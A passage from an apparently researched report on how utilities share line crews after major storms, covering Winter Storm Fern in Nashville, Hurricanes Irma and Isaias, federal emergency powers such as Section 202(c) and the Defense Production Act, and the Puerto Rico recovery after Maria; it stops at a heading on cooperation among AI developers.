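Most of the gaps are in the most important columns. The Edison Electric Institute's guide gives the number of workers for Katrina and Sandy, and Leo Denault gives it for Irma in Electric Perspectives, but neither gives the number of days.

The worker totals also count different things. The 46,000 workers counted for Katrina had all travelled to the Gulf Coast. The 60,000 for Irma served every state the hurricane hit, while the 6.7 million customers were all in Florida. The 65,000 for Fern were standing ready before the ice fell, and some were presumably in places that needed little repair.

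By a rough count, Irma left more than 110 Florida customers without power for each worker, and Fern left about 15. Yet FPL restored power to half of its customers within a day of Irma, while Nashville's utility needed 64 hours to reach half after Fern. The number of customers without power is evidently a poor guide to the amount of repair work. One broken transmission line can black out a town, and a few crews can fix it in an afternoon. Ice brings down branches on thousands of small lines, each of which needs a crew.

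### Sandy and the missing rule for sharing

Two storms required large restoration efforts before Superstorm Sandy. Hurricane Irene cut power to about nine million customers in August 2011, and nearly 50,000 workers helped restore it in 14 states and the District of Columbia. In June 2012, a derecho, a fast-moving line of violent windstorms, left more than four million people in Ohio and the Mid-Atlantic without power. About 30,000 workers joined the response. Maryland's regulators later questioned whether the response was fair.

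Four months later, Sandy hit the territory of all three of the Northeast's small mutual assistance groups. Their members had to look for crews in the same distant regions at the same time, and the industry had no agreed rule for who should get the crews. Consolidated Edison's early requests had already gone almost unanswered.

Tens of thousands of workers eventually came from almost every state and from Canada, in what the Edison Electric Institute called the biggest post-storm restoration the industry had ever undertaken. But the industry failed to divide them well and get them there early. The merger of the three groups and the National Response Event framework were meant to fix these problems.

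EEI's diagnosis is believable, since an industry seldom volunteers that its own system fell short. It is also convenient for the industry, because it attributes the shortfall to the number of groups rather than to any company that kept its crews at home.

### Irma and the limits of a national pool

The new framework had its first big test in 2017. Hurricane Harvey cut power to more than 250,000 customers in Texas and Louisiana that August, and the industry sent 10,000 workers. Hurricane Irma followed within weeks and cut power to nearly two-thirds of Florida's customers.

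Denault credited the framework and the regional groups with a response that "quickly restored power". The workforce was large, but the framework did not prevent the shortage of line workers in the Southeast just before Irma arrived. A national pool can divide crews more fairly than nine regional groups could, but it can't add crews or release those whose employers expect the same hurricane.

### Winter Storm Fern

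Winter Storm Fern spread snow and ice from the Southwest to the Mid-Atlantic starting on 24 January 2026. In a joint statement published on 29 January, the three utility trade associations said that 65,000 workers had been ready before the storm (American Public Power Association, 2026). *Two Weeks After Fern* (T&D World, 2026) reports that outages peaked above one million customers and that EEI called the response the largest mutual assistance effort since Sandy.

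Utilities had restored power to nearly 750,000 customers by the morning of 29 January. The evening before, the ESCC held its third call of the storm with senior officials. On the call, the worst-hit utilities reported directly to the White House and the Energy Department. Federal and state governments also sent people to clear roads and trees.

EEI's *An Historic Restoration Effort* (2026) reports that about 90% of affected customers had power back by 1 February, eight days after the storm began. Some of the rest could not yet receive power because ice or a falling tree had damaged the point where the wires meet the house, and an electrician might have to inspect it first.

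Ice storms can also damage lines that crews have already repaired. An employee of Middle Tennessee Electric, a cooperative near Nashville, explained in NRECA's *'A Crash Course in Who We Are'* that a repaired line stays repaired after a hurricane, but after an ice storm a weakened tree can fall on it days later. More workers don't help much with this problem, which probably explains a good part of the eight days.

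The largest groups of outside workers had not yet arrived in Nashville when EEI's president, Drew Maloney, said in the joint statement that mutual assistance had "ensured we have enough workers in place".

### Twelve days in Nashville

At the peak of Winter Storm Fern, 231,749 customers of Nashville Electric Service (NES), the city's public power utility, were without power, or 49% of the total. NES's response is the best-documented part of Fern because two law firms hired PA Consulting to investigate it. PA Consulting's *Winter Storm Fern After Action Review* (2026) draws on 176 data requests and interviews with 60 people, including line workers, contractors and board members.

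| Date | Outside help | Customers restored |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | NES asks its two regular contractors for extra crews. They have none to spare | – |
| 25 January | Ice does most of its damage. About 640 people are working on the response | – |
| 27–28 January | NES approaches other contractors, and Huntsville Utilities in Alabama | About 50% |
| 31 January | The first large group arrives, mostly contractors | About 70% on the previous day |
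| 2 February | The second large group arrives, mostly from other utilities | About 90% |
| 4 February | The workforce peaks at about 3,320 | 95% |
| 6 February | The remaining crews go home | 99% |

NES had bad luck with the forecast. On 20 January forecasters expected the freezing rain to fall mainly south of Nashville. Over the next three days the predicted zone of heaviest ice moved north, and the ice forecast for the city rose from about a quarter of an inch to between half and three-quarters of an inch. Utilities further south had presumably started calling contractors while forecasters still expected snow in Nashville. When NES called its two regular contractors two days before the storm, both had already promised their spare crews to other utilities.

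But NES then lost several more days. It had no method for estimating from a forecast how many crews it would need, so it called contractors without a number in mind. Florida Power & Light and Chicago's Commonwealth Edison routinely use models for this. NES had also never used more than 500 outside workers for a storm, and interviewees described a culture of pride in fixing the system with its own people. Its last emergency exercise, in 2024, simulated a cyberattack (Hall, 2026, *NES ice storm review finds delayed response, tree trimming failures*).

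In PA's account, NES became a "passive recipient" of whatever crews other utilities released. The allocation system worked in a sense, since crews did move on to Nashville when they finished elsewhere. But under such a system, the last utility to ask for help has to wait for crews to finish work for the others.

NES is not investor-owned, so it was also not part of EEI's network, which is the largest. It turned to public power associations in Tennessee and the surrounding valley, but many of their members were dealing with the same storm. On 31 January it asked for help from more distant public power utilities, including Austin Energy and San Antonio's CPS Energy. PA advised NES to join more mutual assistance networks and build ties with investor-owned companies and their contractors.

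Employees of other utilities made up only about 15% of the workforce at its peak, or roughly 500 people. Contractors made up about 60%, half of them from firms that did not normally work for NES. NES's own staff were another 15%, and the rest included the Tennessee National Guard and state and city road crews. Most of the workers from other utilities arrived on 2 February, when about 90% of customers already had power, so others did most of the work of restoring power to Nashville's first 200,000 customers.

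### How much faster could it have been?

PA estimated that outside crews could have shortened the restoration by two to five days if they had arrived earlier. Its model used the same basic arithmetic as the invented example of 20,000 repair jobs, but also let the consultants change when the crews arrived and left.

In PA's model, adding 600 workers on the third day would have brought 95% restoration forward by about three days, but adding them on the fifth day would have brought it forward by only 1.3 days. Extra crews would have achieved little on the first two days, because ice was still building up and trees were still falling on repaired lines. PA also modelled an ideal case with unlimited crews, perfect knowledge of the damage and no mistakes, in which NES would have reached 95% on 29 January, six days sooner than it actually did.

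The model fits what happened, but nobody can check its estimate of what would have happened if Nashville had asked for help on time. It also counts only Nashville's customers. If the 600 workers had come from a Mississippi town with just as much ice, customers there would have waited longer, and the country would have gained little.

The gain would be real if the crews had been idle elsewhere. PA found some sign of this, since contractors became available once the danger had passed at the utilities that had booked them. Booking early secures crews for the most worried company, which isn't always the one the storm hits hardest. Asking early still makes sense for any single utility, but if every utility does it, more crews will wait in the wrong places unless someone can move them when the forecast changes.

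### The complaints

On 30 January, while about 70,000 homes and businesses were still without power, Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published a letter to NES citing a press report that the utility had turned down an offer of line workers. The same day, Governor Bill Lee asked for a clear timeline and openness about how many line workers NES had deployed (Tennessee Governor's Office, *Gov. Lee Issues Statement on NES Winter Storm Response*, 2026).

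A commission appointed by Nashville's mayor reached a similar view in its interim report in August, finding that NES "delayed requesting and acquiring outside help" (Hall, 2026, *Winter Storm Response Commission finds Metro Government failures in January ice storm*). One contractor with crews nearby had offered to help and never heard back. The commission also faulted the city's emergency office and found "significant shortfalls in both planning and execution", as quoted by the public radio station WPLN.

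What the contractor described is hard to excuse. NES started with 120 of its own line workers and 40 from contractors in the field, according to Nashville Scene, and took days to build up to a peak of about 1,900. Axios' *After-action report details NES mistakes during ice storm response* (2026) reported that NES told the consultants' reviewers it was already making changes, including bringing in outside line workers faster.

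Nashville reached 90% restoration on 2 February, one day after EEI reported the same figure for all affected areas combined, so its recovery was less unusual than the public anger suggests. Customers had other reasons to be angry. The outage map, text-message service and outage phone line all failed at some point, and some people received messages that their power was back when it was not. For a week, NES gave no estimate of when power would return. WPLN reported 29 weather-related deaths in Tennessee, but that statewide count does not separate out deaths caused by the outages.

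To produce the estimates it lacked, NES hired staff from DTE Energy, an investor-owned utility in Michigan with long experience of predicting restoration times. They arrived on 29 January, and NES published its first estimates two days later. The estimates were useful to every customer, and producing them took only a few specialists, who needed no bucket trucks and little lodging.

### What limits the crews that come

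A utility that borrows hundreds of crews has to tell each of them where to go, what is broken and which lines are live. NES's systems could not do this for that many crews. Its control room had no way to send jobs electronically to outside crews other than its usual contractors, so staff assigned and tracked repairs by hand in a shared spreadsheet. Early on, crews often had to inspect the damage themselves and work out which parts they needed.

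NES handled these problems reasonably well by improvising. It brought back five retired employees, mostly as supervisors, and hired a contractor, Bird Electric, to find and coordinate crews. Its safety rules for protective gloves were stricter than those of some visiting firms, so it supplied gloves to workers who lacked them. The National Guard packed kits of repair parts so that trained workers could keep working on the lines. Crews gathered at a shopping mall, a state office complex and a vacant lot. PA found little evidence that crews had to wait long for work or materials.

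A shortage of line workers hurt Nashville in the first week, but later it had more than it could use well. On 4 February, about 3,320 people were working to restore power to the last 5% of customers, fewer than four customers per worker. According to PA, the last repairs depend on access and on doing the work in the right order, so adding crews doesn't necessarily speed them up.

Elsewhere, housing and supplies can become the main constraint, and FPL's logistics bill for the 2024 hurricanes shows how much support a large visiting workforce needs. A utility can't house a thousand people overnight if it must seek approval for every block of hotel rooms. PA recommended that NES have procedures ready for lodging and meals, raise spending limits in emergencies, and give purchasing cards to logistics staff.

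### Hurricane Isaias

On early figures, the response to Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 looks better than the response to Fern. Isaias came ashore at Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. More than 400,000 Alabama Power customers lost power, and the utility restored service to about 95% of them within roughly 36 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Alabama Power Completes Isaias Restoration After More Than 400,000 Customer Outages* (2026). Alabama Power (2026) announced on 15 October that it had finished its repairs.

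FPL took longer. By the night of 12 October, it had restored power to more than 85% of its affected customers and had nearly finished in six of eight counties (Marquez, 2026, *Florida Power & Light Achieves Near-Total Restoration in Six Florida Counties Post-Isaias*). It had aimed to reach 95% that day but moved the target to 13 October (Bestor, 2026, *FPL delays 95% power restoration goal*). The target covered only customers whose homes could safely receive power. Okaloosa County, which includes Destin, had full power again about five days after landfall (Crestview News Bulletin, 2026, *FPL efforts get Okaloosa County back to full power*).

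Small utilities suffered most in proportion to their size. About 68,900 Choctawhatchee Electric Cooperative customers, or 90% of its system, lost power, according to WFTV's *KUA and OUC sent 30 workers* (2026). Kissimmee's city-owned utility sent 13 workers to this cooperative, so help passed between different kinds of utility more easily than it had in Nashville. Orlando's utility sent 17 people to Robertsdale, Alabama, on the morning of the day the storm struck.

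The industry does not seem to have published a total for outside workers, so it is hard to compare the effort with the one after Fern. On 1 December Florida's regulators let FPL collect more than $350 million from customers for the repairs and for refilling its storm reserve, according to *FPL gets OK for Isaias recovery costs* (Turner, 2026).

### What the figures can show

Nearly all of the national numbers come from utilities or their trade associations, which benefit when the public thinks well of the system. The numbers may still be accurate, since anyone could watch the outage totals fall and state regulators can check a company's records. But the industry chooses which numbers to announce, and it announces how many workers responded far more readily than how many days restoration took. A count of workers measures effort, and in Nashville it peaked when the work was nearly over.

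Restoration times also depend on the endpoint used. PA put Nashville's restoration at 12 days because it stopped counting at 99%, which it called the industry's usual threshold. WPLN, reporting on PA's preliminary findings, gave 16 days to complete restoration. The 12-day figure leaves out the time it took to reconnect the last 1%, more than 2,000 of the 231,749 homes and businesses that lost power.

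A harder problem is the lack of a comparison group. Every large utility in a major storm borrows or hires outside crews, so nobody can observe how the same storm would have gone without them. The usual substitute is an earlier storm, as in FPL's comparison of Irma with Wilma, but Nashville's history shows that this can be very misleading.

| Storm in Nashville | Customers out at peak | Days to restore |
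|---|---|---|
| Ice storm, February 1994 | 150,000 | 10 |
| Tornadoes, March 2020 | 50,124 | 10 |
| Derecho, May 2020 | 150,193 | 7 |
| Winter Storm Fern, January 2026 | 231,749 | 12 |

The derecho cut off three times as many customers as the tornadoes had two months earlier, yet NES restored power three days faster. Tornadoes destroy everything along a narrow path, so crews have to rebuild the lines from scratch. The two ice storms are a fairer comparison. After Fern, NES restored power to about 50% more customers than in 1994 and took only two days longer. More outside help might explain the faster pace, but so might better equipment or thinner ice.

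Stronger grids also complicate the comparison. Walton reported that after Isaias, utilities said modernization had kept more customers connected and sped up repairs for the others. FPL reported that its underground lines had performed eight times better than its overhead lines. A utility that buries lines and installs switches that route power around damage will restore customers faster in the next hurricane, even with the same number of borrowed crews. Some of the improvement since Sandy that the industry attributes to mutual assistance must therefore come from these upgrades.

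Comparing neighbouring utilities in the same storm is a better test. Middle Tennessee Electric finished its repairs after Fern quickly, with 400 to 500 contractors and mutual aid workers, and was among the organizations NES asked for help on 31 January. The contrast supports PA's view that early help matters, but this is only one pair of utilities, and the ice was uneven. The worst damage was in southwest Davidson County, inside NES's territory.

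Isolating the effect of borrowed crews would require records from many utilities and storms, including the number of broken poles and the date each crew arrived. Utilities already collect much of this to justify their bills. FPL, for example, can produce invoices for individual crews from a hurricane nine years ago. However, customers still can't look up how many days the industry took to restore power to 90% of customers after Sandy.

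## What can the government order, and how has it done when it took charge?

No federal official ordered line crews to Nashville or the Florida Panhandle, and federal law probably would not have allowed it. The government's emergency powers over electricity mostly concern which power plants run, which lines connect, and who loses power when supply is short. They barely cover the repair of broken wires. In Puerto Rico in 2017, however, the federal government did take on repairing the wires, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power to return.

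| Power | Who uses it | When | How long | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability rules | Grid operators, under rules that NERC writes and FERC approves | Whenever the high-voltage grid is in danger | As long as the danger lasts | Utilities, which pass the cost on to customers |
| Section 202(c) order | The Energy Secretary | War, or an emergency the Secretary finds to exist | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law | Mostly electricity customers, with FERC settling disputes |
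| Section 215A order | The Energy Secretary, after a written directive from the president | An attack on the grid or a severe solar storm | 15 days, renewable | Mostly electricity customers |
| Defense Production Act (DPA) priority order | The president, or an agency acting for the president | When national defence requires it, which includes restoring critical infrastructure | Until the supplier fills the order | The buyer |
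| DPA production funding | The president, or an agency acting for the president | When industry cannot make enough of something essential | Until the money runs out | Taxpayers |
| DPA voluntary agreement | Companies, with a federal agency as sponsor | When there is a threat to national defence or preparedness | Up to five years, renewable | The companies that join |

### Cutting off some customers to protect the rest

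On 14 August 2003, overloaded power lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees. A utility's alarm software had failed, and its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. The outages spread until about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had no power. The American and Canadian task force that investigated concluded that the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time.

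Reliability rules were voluntary then. Congress made them mandatory in 2005, and the first enforceable rules took effect in 2007, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The rules cover such things as trimming trees near transmission lines, training operators and planning for emergencies.

They also give the regional reliability coordinators the authority that was needed in the Ohio case. A coordinator can order a utility to disconnect customers, and the utility must obey unless doing so would endanger people, damage equipment or break the law. The utility usually chooses which neighbourhoods lose power and tries to rotate the cuts. Coordinators announce shortages using three alert levels. The third means that power cuts are under way or about to start.

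The largest use of this authority came during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts. The grid did not collapse, but millions of people lost heat. In many places they went without it for days because utilities could not rotate cuts that large. More than 200 people died in the storm, many of them from the cold.

Congress created the duty to obey these orders, but private operators issue them within minutes and without asking an official. This works partly because the decision is narrow and the operators make it under rules everyone accepted beforehand.

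### Orders that grid operators ask for

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act dates from 1935 and lets the Energy Secretary order almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. Only orders that may conflict with environmental rules are limited to 90 days, and the Department of Energy can renew those for as long as it considers them necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how the department has used this power.

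By one count, the government used the authority 29 times before 2000, including 22 times in connection with the Second World War. The research service counted 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them in 2025 and 2026.

Most orders since 2000 have started when a utility or grid operator expected to run short of power and asked DOE to let certain plants run harder than their pollution permits allow, so in practice the orders are closer to permits. One such order, for Texas in September 2023, lasted four hours on each of two days.

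All the orders during Winter Storm Fern were of this kind. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 15 new orders and five extensions between 24 and 31 January, each issued after an application. APPA's count of eight matches the number issued by 26 January. The orders went to the grid operators of Texas, New York, New England and the mid-Atlantic, to Duke Energy, and to several public power utilities in Florida. The mid-Atlantic operator, PJM, could run specified plants regardless of environmental permits or state law, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Amid Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

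The Department of Energy issued its Fern orders quickly, taking just under five hours on average, according to its *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*.

Some of the orders also took the new step of letting grid operators call on backup generators that belong to data centres and other large customers, which normally run only when the owner's supply fails. The Department of Energy estimated that more than 35,000 megawatts of this capacity sat unused across the country (*Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid*, 2026). On 2 February, more than 100 local organizations in Florida ran about 300 megawatts of it. That is less than 1% of the national estimate, though Florida presumably needed only a small part of that capacity.

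### What the Fern orders could not fix

The department credits its actions with preventing blackouts. It points out that about a million people lost power in Fern, compared with more than 4.5 million in Texas during Uri, although Fern was the more severe storm and affected more Americans.

The comparison mixes two kinds of outage. Texas ran short of generation during Uri, and a 202(c) order can help with that by allowing more plants to run. The department blames the failure of renewable generation for the shortage, but a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that most of the generating units that failed burned natural gas. In Fern, ice and falling trees broke local lines, and running more plants can't restore power to homes whose lines are down.

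None of the 20 orders went to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that supplies power to Nashville's utility. The orders dealt with generation, while contractors and mutual assistance crews repaired the wires, and neither could have replaced the other.

The orders may well have prevented power cuts elsewhere. Cold weather strained several regional grids, and operators probably wouldn't have asked for the orders unless there was some risk of running short. But DOE's account doesn't show how many customers would have lost power without them.

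### Orders that nobody asked for

In May 2025 the department began using the same law very differently. Consumers Energy, an investor-owned utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, at the end of that month. It had spent several years arranging replacements, and state regulators and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, had approved the plan. On 23 May, eight days before the closing date, DOE ordered that the plant stay available.

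The department has renewed the order every 90 days since. The seventh, issued on 13 November 2026, runs until 12 February 2027. Similar orders have kept an oil- and gas-burning plant in Pennsylvania and coal plants in Washington state, Indiana, Colorado and Florida from closing. By April 2026 the orders had delayed the retirement of at least 4,400 megawatts of coal capacity, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

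The grid operator does not appear to have requested the order in any of these cases, though PJM, which covers Pennsylvania, issued a supportive statement afterwards. *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, calls the Campbell order unprecedented in several ways.

The Department of Energy bases its argument on future supply and demand. Under the law, a shortage of generating facilities can be an emergency, and the department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) relies on such a shortage in PJM's region. In July 2025 the department projected that demand would grow by 101,000 megawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centres. The expected shortage would rise from about 8 hours a year to 817 if utilities retired plants as planned, and to about 270 if they retired none.

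The concern about a shortage is real, and keeping old plants open would help. But DOE acknowledged that operators would not let demand outrun supply in this way, so the projection is as much a warning about data centres as about coal. A shortage expected in 2030 also gives states and utilities time to act, and under DOE's own 1981 regulations, utilities are supposed to solve long-term problems themselves.

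Campbell ran during Fern, at more than 650 megawatts every day from 21 January to 1 February. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the administration's support for coal had saved hundreds of American lives. That claim is a guess, because the department did not estimate what MISO would have done without the plant. Regulators had approved replacements that were meant to supply more than Campbell did.

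### The bill for keeping a plant open

Keeping Campbell ready has cost well over half a million dollars a day:

- $29 million in the first 38 days, Utility Dive reported;
- $80 million by 30 September 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025);
- more than $300 million by November 2026, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

Canary Media reported a much lower figure, $43 million, which the company's lawyer gave in court, and much higher estimates from opponents. The lawyer's figure was a net cost and may cover only the first order, the one before the court.

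By law, FERC decides who pays when the parties can't agree. Consumers Energy filed a complaint with FERC two weeks after the first order, and DOE referred the question to FERC a week later, according to Consumers Energy (2026). In August 2025 FERC spread the cost across MISO's northern and central regions, refusing to limit it to Michigan or extend it to the South. Customers across PJM's territory pay the cost for the Pennsylvania plant.

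Other owners have also sought to recover their costs. Latitude Media's *In Michigan, Trump's coal plant orders have a $42 million price tag* reported that the owners of the Schahfer plant in Indiana asked for about $21 million from the whole MISO region for 90 days. The Centralia plant in Washington state produced nothing during a 90-day order, but its owner will still be paid. FERC rejected the owner's plan for recovering nearly $20 million only because the plan would have charged utilities in the Northwest alone, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit*.

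Consumers Energy had expected closing Campbell to help save its customers $600 million by 2040, but it joined the court case to protect its right to recover its costs rather than to challenge the order. As with storm repairs, a utility that can pass its costs on to customers has little reason to object to them. In this case, though, the federal government decides on the spending instead of the utility, and customers in several states pay for it.

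### What the court decided

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations sued. On 11 September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the first Campbell order 3–0. It was the first ruling against the series (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*).

In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the court, the D.C. Circuit, described three relevant parts of Section 202. The first helps utilities coordinate voluntarily through regional grid operators. The second lets FERC order a connection or a sale of power if a state or utility asks. Only the third lets DOE act without a request, and the court inferred from this sequence that Congress meant it to be close to a last resort. States have also controlled which power plants open and close for almost a century.

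The court therefore held that DOE must identify a risk of substantial harm that needs its own immediate action because states, utilities and grid operators can't or won't deal with it. A retirement that regulators had studied for years did not qualify. The court also worried that DOE's reading "invites frequent federal interventions", according to Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

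The ruling has changed little so far. DOE renewed the Centralia order the same day, renewed the Indiana and Colorado orders within two weeks, and issued the seventh Campbell order two months later. DOE may argue that each new order rests on new facts. The order the court struck down had expired more than a year earlier. A 90-day order expires long before a court can review it, and DOE can then issue another, so the time limit restrains the department less than Congress presumably expected.

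Two bills in Congress would tighten the law. One would allow DOE to delay a retirement only when the grid operator requests it and nothing else would work. The other would limit every order to 90 days and to emergencies that already exist or will begin within six months.

### Orders after an attack

Section 202(c) covers power shortages, but an attack might leave the grid with enough power and no safe way to operate. Congress added Section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to cover such cases, as the Department of Energy (2018) explained in its rule on the procedure.

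The Energy Secretary can issue orders during a "grid security emergency", which is a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, severe solar storm or physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of critical parts of the grid or threatens to. The U.S. Code requires the president to first identify the emergency to the secretary in writing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the secretary can then give orders to NERC, its regional bodies, and anyone who owns, operates or uses critical electric infrastructure. Each order expires after at most 15 days unless the president authorizes another.

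These orders could reach further than the others. The secretary might tell a utility to disconnect a control system from the internet, or to keep power flowing to a military base while other customers go without. FERC can let companies recover large costs that they could not otherwise recover. Military sites and other critical defence facilities pay the extra cost of protecting their own supply.

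Congress requires the secretary to consult the ESCC before giving an order, if there is time. An official in Washington is unlikely to know which switch to open in an Ohio substation, and a wrong order could spread the blackout, but the ESCC could at least find the executives whose engineers know.

No president seems to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how well the emergency powers would work. The Metcalf shooting happened before the law existed, and it might not have qualified anyway because the utility avoided a blackout.

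### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It has since expanded the Act's definition of national defence to cover disaster relief and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, including electricity.

The first of the government's main powers is to put a priority rating on a contract. A supplier must accept the contract if it normally sells the item, and must fill it before unrated orders. If this delays another customer's order, the Act protects the supplier from a lawsuit. The supplier still gets paid, so the burden falls on the customer whose order is delayed. A priority rating on a transformer could put a blacked-out city ahead of a factory, but it would not increase the number of transformers.

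The Act does not let the government force anyone to work, and its priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment. An agency might still be able to put a rating on a contract with a company that supplies line crews, but a utility that doesn't sell line work to outsiders might argue that the rule doesn't apply to it.

The government's second power is to fund expanded production through grants, loans and advance purchases. President Biden declared in June 2022 that transformers and other grid components qualified for this support. But a declaration does not supply the funds, and the first DPA money that DOE offered under that effort went to heat pumps. Nearly four years after the declaration, the ESCC was still describing a supply crisis.

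The third power, in Section 708, helps companies that want to cooperate but fear antitrust law. In ordinary times, competitors who divide customers or agree who will produce what may be breaking the law. A Section 708 agreement gives them a defence, and the procedure for making one has several steps:

1. The president, or an official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparedness.
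2. The sponsoring agency drafts the agreement with the companies and consults the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission.
3. The Attorney General finds that no approach with less effect on competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The agency publishes the agreement, and companies decide whether to join.
5. Federal officials attend the meetings, and the companies keep records that antitrust enforcers can inspect.

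The antitrust protection is a defence in court, not immunity from a suit. A company has to show that it was carrying out the agreement and following the rules. The defence fails if the company's purpose was to break antitrust law.

The procedure is also slow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, FEMA sponsored an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. It took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency, so an agreement signed in advance would have been more useful.

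The electricity industry does not seem to have a Section 708 agreement for line crews, and it probably doesn't need one. Two utilities with separate territories can divide crews without affecting what either charges its customers. Companies that compete for the same buyers would have more reason to want the antitrust defence such an agreement provides.

### Puerto Rico and the Whitefish contract

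None of these powers puts wires back up. In Puerto Rico the federal government tried to do that work itself.

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut off power to all of the roughly 1.5 million customers of the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), the government-owned utility. Hurricane Irma had passed just to the north two weeks earlier and cut off about a million customers, many of whom still had no power when Maria hit. PREPA's main power plants were in the south and fed the capital in the north over lines that crossed the mountains.

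PREPA had entered bankruptcy that July with debts of about $9 billion. It had put off maintenance for years and lost many experienced workers.

A utility in that position would normally ask for mutual assistance before the storm, or at least the day after. The American Public Power Association was ready to organize help, but PREPA did not ask. PREPA's director later told Congress that the utility could not have handled the logistics of housing and feeding visiting crews. PREPA also had good reason to doubt that it could pay them.

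Instead, PREPA hired Whitefish Energy, a small Montana firm that had two full-time employees when Maria struck, under a contract worth up to $300 million. Whitefish would bring subcontractors and look after them, and it did not insist on a large payment in advance. It charged $319 an hour for a subcontracted lineworker. Seven years later, the storm contractor in the CenterPoint sample charged an ordinary rate of $254 an hour.

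The contract caused an uproar, and FEMA publicly expressed significant concerns about it. On 29 October the governor called for its cancellation. PREPA asked the mainland industry for mutual assistance two days later, 41 days after Maria's landfall. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that PREPA's contracts with Whitefish and with Cobra, a larger contractor, did not fully comply with federal law and programme rules. The inspector general also faulted FEMA.

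### The Army Corps takes on a grid

On 30 September, ten days after the storm, FEMA assigned the Army Corps of Engineers to help restore the grid. The Corps usually supplies emergency generators to places such as hospitals and water plants after a disaster. It had never led the repair of an entire American power grid, had no line crews of its own, and had no contracts ready for the work. It awarded its first large repair contracts in mid-October.

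The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the effort in *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019). It described the federal role as far larger than usual and linked this to PREPA's failure to seek mutual assistance at the start. Shortages of materials, mountainous terrain and the distance from the mainland also slowed the work.

FEMA was poorly placed to help. In a review of the hurricane season published in 2018, it acknowledged that its plans had underestimated what Puerto Rico would need. Its warehouse on the island had already sent out more than 80% of its stock after Irma. The inspector general later found that FEMA had lost track of about 38% of its shipments of food, water and other supplies to Puerto Rico, and that those that arrived took 69 days on average to reach their destinations. Those figures exclude poles and wire, which moved through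 the same ports and roads.

By winter, PREPA's employees, its contractors, the Corps' contractors and mutual assistance crews were working on the same grid. The mainland industry sent a retired Consolidated Edison executive to coordinate them. Even so, in January 2018 federal officials had to go into a PREPA warehouse to get repair materials that crews elsewhere on the island needed. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that the Corps had not properly monitored its repair contractors or checked their bills.

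PREPA reported on 29 December, 100 days after the storm, that 55% of its customers had power. The Corps ended its repair mission in May 2018, when about 1% of customers still had no power, and PREPA reconnected the last neighbourhood in August.

### Was it the government's fault?

Irma hit Florida that same month, and FPL restored power to half its affected customers in a day. Government leadership was only one of the differences between the two recoveries.

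| | Florida after Irma | Puerto Rico after Maria | U.S. Virgin Islands after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the repairs? | The utilities | PREPA and the Army Corps | The local utility |
| When did outside crews come? | Thousands before landfall | Mostly from late October | Within weeks |
| How did crews get there? | By road | By air, with trucks by sea | By air, with trucks by sea |
| Could the utility pay? | Yes, from customers | No; it was bankrupt | Only with difficulty |
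| When did power return? | FPL: half in 1 day | About half in 100 days | Most by January 2018 |

Differences in damage explain much of the gap. Irma damaged local lines over a wide area of Florida but left most of the high-voltage network standing. Maria wrecked both kinds of lines in Puerto Rico, where Irma had already damaged the grid and PREPA had neglected it. That neglect still matters, and in November 2026 DOE renewed Section 202(c) orders requiring PREPA to run certain plants and clear vegetation around transmission lines. The Congressional Research Service has found no other 202(c) orders since 2000 on clearing vegetation.

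The response took weeks longer because Puerto Rico is an island. Bucket trucks and poles have to reach San Juan by barge, whereas a truck can drive from Alabama to Miami in a day.

PREPA's insolvency had caused harm earlier by keeping it from asking for help. Few utilities would send hundreds of workers to one that couldn't pay for them. FEMA could reimburse a public power utility, but only later and only for eligible work. FEMA paid for the Corps' mission, but it might have done more good by guaranteeing payment to utilities that sent crews in the first week.

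The 41 days between the storm and PREPA's request are a rough limit on the time lost to the poor start. If PREPA had asked on the day of the storm and the restoration had otherwise gone the same way, the last customers would still have waited more than nine months. An early request could have saved more than 41 days if it had also brought more crews, but it could not have made the restoration as fast as Florida's.

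Government also tends to take over when the usual system has already failed. Puerto Rico had no working mutual assistance effort when the federal government stepped in. A simple comparison of utility-led and government-led repairs will therefore make government look worse than it is. Still, the Corps had to find contractors, learn the grid and set up its oversight during the emergency, while utilities that lend crews do most of this in advance.

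The Virgin Islands are a better comparison, because both hurricanes hit the territory, crews also had to arrive by air and sea, and its utility was also short of money. The utility brought in contractors and mainland public power crews early and led the repairs itself with federal money. It restored power to most customers months before Puerto Rico did. The comparison is only suggestive, since the territory has about 55,000 customers, fewer than were still without power in Nashville a week after the ice storm.

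## How do rival AI developers cooperate in an emergency now?

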